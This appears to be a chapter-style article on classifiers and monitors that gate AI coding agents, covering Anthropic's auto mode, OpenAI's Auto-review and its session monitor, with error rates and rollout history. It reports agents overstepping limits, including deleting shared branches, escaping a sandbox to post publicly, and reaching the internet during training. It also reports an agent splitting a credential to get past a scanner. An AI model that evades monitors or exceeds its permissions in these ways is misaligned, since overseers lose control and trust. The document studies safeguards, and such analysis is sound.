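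## AI monitors that stop an agent before it acts

Anthropic began blocking without waiting for such an incident. In March 2026, it launched *auto mode*, in which a classifier answers the permission prompts that Claude Code's users had nearly always approved.

### What skips the classifier

Many of a coding agent's actions never reach the classifier. Anthropic describes three steps, and Claude Code applies the first one that fits:

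1. It allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching for text. It also allows actions that match a narrow rule the user has written.
2. It allows edits to files inside the user's project, because the user can inspect and undo them with version control, the system that records each change to the code.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier, including most commands, requests to websites and changes to files outside the project.

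Reviewing edits inside the project would gain little under the cost rule, because easily undone mistakes do little harm. Auto mode also suspends the user's broadest rules, such as one that lets the agent run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review.

The classifier receives what the user has typed and the commands the agent has issued. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that an agent with a bad plan can't argue for it. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have planted instructions. When Anthropic tried including this material, the classifier got worse at spotting dangerous actions. A version given only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for.

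The classifier has to judge whether the user authorised the action, which is harder than recognising a dangerous command. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). Claude began deleting branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the ones on their own machine. Auto mode is designed to block this because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible.

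### A quick stage and a slower one

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, a model answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. Actions it allows can run without further review. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same information again and reasons before giving a final answer. Most actions pass the first stage, so few have to wait for the second.

Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions:

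| | Harmless actions wrongly blocked (10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the wrong blocks but lets more harmful actions through. In the earlier example of a million actions, 100 of them harmful, it would prevent about 81,000 wrong blocks and miss about 10 more harmful actions. Anthropic would do better without the second stage only if missing one harmful action was worse than about 7,800 wrong blocks.

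The 17% is the least certain figure in the table. It represents about nine misses in only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" is asking for a proposed code change to be tidied up, but hasn't agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no change worth its side effects. The rules may have become stricter since. *Permission modes*, Anthropic's documentation for the product, now tells users to name both the action and what makes it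 dangerous. "You can force-push" is not enough, because it doesn't name the branch.

These error rates are for the version Anthropic launched in March. For the August version, Anthropic reports that the AI safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with artificial cases, and that the share the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. The announcement does not include a new rate of wrong blocks, which may have risen as the classifier became stricter.

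### Why a wrong block costs so little

When auto mode wrongly blocks a command, the agent works out why and changes its approach, usually in a single retry, whereas a person has to do that work when a compiler wrongly rejects a program. The agent also has instructions not to evade the block. A gate can therefore be useful even with very low precision. The classifier once stopped Claude from ending processes across about 2,000 of Anthropic's pods and deleting training jobs that were using hundreds of GPUs. Preventing one such incident could justify thousands of retries.

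OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar gate called Auto-review. In internal use, OpenAI found that Codex reached an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. The remaining share isn't a failure rate for wrong blocks, because many of those cases may have had no safe way to do the job. If half of all wrong blocks took five minutes of a person's time and the rest took none, the average would be two and a half minutes. With one harmful action in 10,000, blocking would then be worthwhile if a harmful action did damage equal to more than about 2.3 hours of work. If every wrong block took only a six-second retry, that threshold would be six minutes.

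Random errors alone will rarely take an agent to the limit of three denials in a row or 20 in a session. If the classifier wrongly blocked harmless actions independently at a rate of 0.4%, an agent would get three wrong blocks in a row about once in 16 million attempts, and would need about 5,000 harmless actions to reach 20. An agent that reaches the limit may be repeatedly attempting something dangerous, or the classifier may lack relevant information, such as that a storage server belongs to the user's company. Anthropic considers missing information about the user's systems the usual cause. An administrator can fix this by adding the server to a list of trusted ones, and approving a single action also lets auto mode continue.

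By November 2026, Anthropic had changed its system so that an unattended agent that reached the limit could keep working, although the blocked action still didn't run. This saves hours of work when the classifier is wrong, but it also gives more attempts to an agent that is trying to get past the classifier. OpenAI's Codex instead stops the run after repeated denials, partly to discourage the agent from looking for ways to fool the reviewer.

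Auto mode is a soft block for most actions, since a user can override it with a specific enough instruction. The exception is sending secrets or private code to an outside destination, which the classifier should never approve. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

### The parts that only warn

Two of auto mode's checks still don't block anything. One looks for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file. When the check finds suspicious text, it adds a warning for the agent and passes the text on. A block might keep the agent from reading harmless pages, such as articles about prompt injection. The warning is also backed up by the classifier, which never sees the page and can still block a dangerous command if the agent follows the attacker's instructions.

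The other is the review of a helper agent's finished work. The helper has already acted by then, and withholding its report wouldn't undo those actions. If the classifier can't review the report, Claude Code delivers it with a note to verify the work, but it refuses an action that is about to run if it can't get a verdict on it.

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, tried 72 prompt injection attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only about one attempt in 1,100 succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the test is weak evidence of how much the warnings and the gate add. The Codex results are more informative. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% of the time with Auto-review. Some of the difference may come from other restrictions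 that full access removes, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

### From an option to the default

Auto mode became available on 24 March 2026, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, an online guide. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a research preview for customers on the Team plan, who had to turn it on themselves. Anthropic recommended using it only in isolated environments and warned that it would sometimes block harmless actions.

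On 7 August, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default a week later for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In late October, it prepared to extend the default to most of its other apps on those plans. Anthropic had hoped in August to include large organisations within about a month, but in October it was still promising to email their administrators before making the change. By late November, its documentation listed auto mode as the default for ordinary terminal sessions on every plan, provided the customer had a recent version, except for organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health privacy law.

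Most individual users therefore got the gate by default less than five months after launch. In its accounts, Anthropic doesn't mention a period when the classifier only warned. The company measured wrong blocks by running the classifier on recorded actions, much as Google runs a new compiler check on its existing code. It then let volunteers use the blocking version. Both steps can reveal errors without teaching people to dismiss warnings.

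Anthropic also judged auto mode by whether it was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts, and its study of paid testers suggested that it was much safer. This standard is easier to meet than a fixed limit on mistakes because the users performed so badly.

Anthropic also had commercial reasons to make the change. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on the company's website, says that people can leave an agent running for hours if they don't have to answer prompts, and that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions. Anthropic also reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. These customers chose auto mode, so they may already have been more productive or had more work that suited it.

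Gusto, a payroll company, found that the classifier had blocked at least one action in about 10% of its session transcripts. Anthropic cites this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". But the figure doesn't show that the blocks were right, because mistaken blocks alone could produce it. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session in which it reviews 26 of them has a 10% chance of at least one wrong block.

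### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked at how much harm agents did in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of the harm and, separately, for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database.

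Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

The users chose which mode to work in, which could explain much of the gap. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he turns off auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on production systems. Anthropic also recommends manual review for high-stakes changes. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm, however well each mode works. But auto mode sessions may involve more actions because they are interrupted less, which would make auto mode look worse than it is.

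The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose 100,000 sessions in each mode included 63 with serious harm, all of which were flagged. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the percentages would be 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for auto, even though both modes were equally dangerous. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it examined or what share of each mode it flagged. A model graded the sessions, and the published account doesn't include a human check of its scores.

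The result is consistent with auto mode preventing harm, but it doesn't show how much. Anthropic could have measured this during the rollout by making auto mode the default for a random half of its users first, then comparing serious harm per action between the two halves, including users who changed the setting.

### OpenAI's monitor that pauses a session

After its staff had trouble with a model built to work on its own for very long periods, OpenAI added a monitor that can stop an agent. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way past it. In one test, staff told it to post its results only in the company's internal chat. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted them on a public website, as the task's general instructions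 suggested.

OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it to follow instructions better over long sessions, and built a monitor that reviews the whole session. If the monitor detects that the model is bypassing a restriction, it can impose a soft block, which pauses the session and alerts the user, who can resume it after deciding that the alert was false.

To test the monitor, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. The company doesn't give the numbers, and the test used incidents staff already knew about. OpenAI then restored limited access, and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious evasion in the model's internal use in the several weeks since. A day later, OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in.

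The first version of these safeguards was deliberately strict, and OpenAI has since adjusted them to interrupt people less often. Most of the software teams described earlier instead start with warnings and plan to become stricter later. Starting strict gives a team a reason to keep improving a check, because users complain about every wrong pause but can ignore a poor warning for years. This approach worked here with a small group of employees whose access OpenAI had already suspended, so even a strict monitor gave them more access than they had during the suspension.

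### An automatic stop in research

In OpenAI's account of its safeguards in November 2026, its coding agents work under a gate that can block actions as well as a monitor that alerts people afterwards. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists four layers: training models to behave as intended, isolating them, blocking dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research. It uses blocking classifiers more once employees or customers have access, and in principle requires employees who use Codex to have Auto-review on. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the reviewer as another agent that decides whether an action may cross the sandbox boundary.

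The research systems also now stop automatically in one situation. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without live internet access. On 20 September, an agent in training used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI didn't stop the work until about two and a half hours after that. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports. It also blocked the route in two independent ways.

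By November, a model that reached the internet during research would set off an automatic pause as well as an alert. The slow response in September suggests that OpenAI added the pause afterwards. If so, this is the closest any of these AI monitors has come to switching from warning to blocking. Blocking is also easier to justify here, because a model in training has no permission to be online, so nearly every flag will be correct. The pause limits the damage but doesn't prevent the model's first connection.

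A separate system stops the work once a person or an automatic rule has decided to intervene. OpenAI's *Control Room* puts the delay at no more than 35 seconds. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take three or four more actions in that time, compared with 360 in the hour that OpenAI's staff may have under the August rules. If Control Room itself breaks down, it fails closed and stops the models' output, which is usually tolerable because research can wait, unlike the websites behind Cloudflare's bot filter.

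### Advantages that most checks lack

Auto mode shows that a gate can reach very many users within months, even when most of its blocks are probably wrong. But it had several advantages over the scanners and email policies that stay warn-only for years.

Most importantly, blocking made the work faster because it replaced permission prompts. If an agent takes 1,000 harmless actions that would each have produced a prompt, a user who spends five seconds on each prompt loses 83 minutes. Auto mode would wrongly block about four of those actions, which would take only 20 minutes to resolve even if a person had to spend five minutes on each. Unlike the seat-belt interlock, which gave drivers a new obstacle, auto mode removed one that most Claude Code users already faced.

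Some users had already turned off permission checks, so auto mode doesn't spare them any prompts. For them, it adds a gate where there was none, as a blocking scanner does for developers who are used to warnings. Anthropic designed auto mode partly for these users but didn't force them to switch. People who had chosen another default kept it, though some were asked once whether they wanted to change it. The rollout therefore shows little about whether users would accept a gate that only slows them down.

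Anthropic also controlled the default setting, so it didn't have to persuade each customer to change it, and it stopped charging subscribers for the computing power that the classifier uses. The classifier checks only what an agent is about to do, so there was no backlog of past mistakes to block anyone's work on the first day. GitHub also controlled the default and had no backlog to clear when it began blocking uploads that contained secret keys.

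These cases are evidence against the idea that safety checks rarely become blocking regardless of circumstances. They are much weaker evidence against the explanations for why so many checks stay warn-only. Both companies started blocking where wrong blocks caused little trouble or flags were nearly always right, and where nobody else had to agree.

### When every step looks harmless

A gate that checks one action at a time is weakest when the harm comes from a series of actions that each look acceptable. When a security scanner stopped OpenAI's long-running model from using a login credential, the model split the credential into pieces that the scanner didn't recognise and put them back together later. It treated the denial as a problem to solve, as an agent should after a wrong block. The persistence that makes retries easy can also help an agent find harmful actions that a gate fails to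 catch.

Auto mode has some protection against this. Its classifier's input includes the earlier commands in a session, so if an agent writes a program and then runs it, the classifier evaluates what the program does. But it still has to classify the next command, which may be harmless in itself.

OpenAI's session monitor checks the whole sequence, but an agent it stops can't retry as easily. If it flags hours of work as possibly heading towards something forbidden, there may be no single command for the agent to replace. The work then waits until a person has read through the session. One engineer told Vorwerck that he started an agent at 10 p.m. and it worked until 5 a.m. A wrong pause at 11 p.m. would have wasted six of those seven hours.

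The chance of a wrong pause also grows over a long run. If a monitor checked a harmless session every ten minutes, and each check had an independent 0.4% chance of wrongly pausing it, a 24-hour run would have a 44% chance of at least one wrong pause. Reducing that to 5% would require an error rate of about 0.04% per check.

After a pause, the user decides whether to continue, but the user wants the task finished and may already have seen several false alarms. Auto mode took decisions away from users in this position. Users may be more careful with a rare pause than with a routine prompt, as they are with the plans Claude Code presents for approval. OpenAI could check this by recording how often users resume paused sessions and by planting a few sessions that users should stop.
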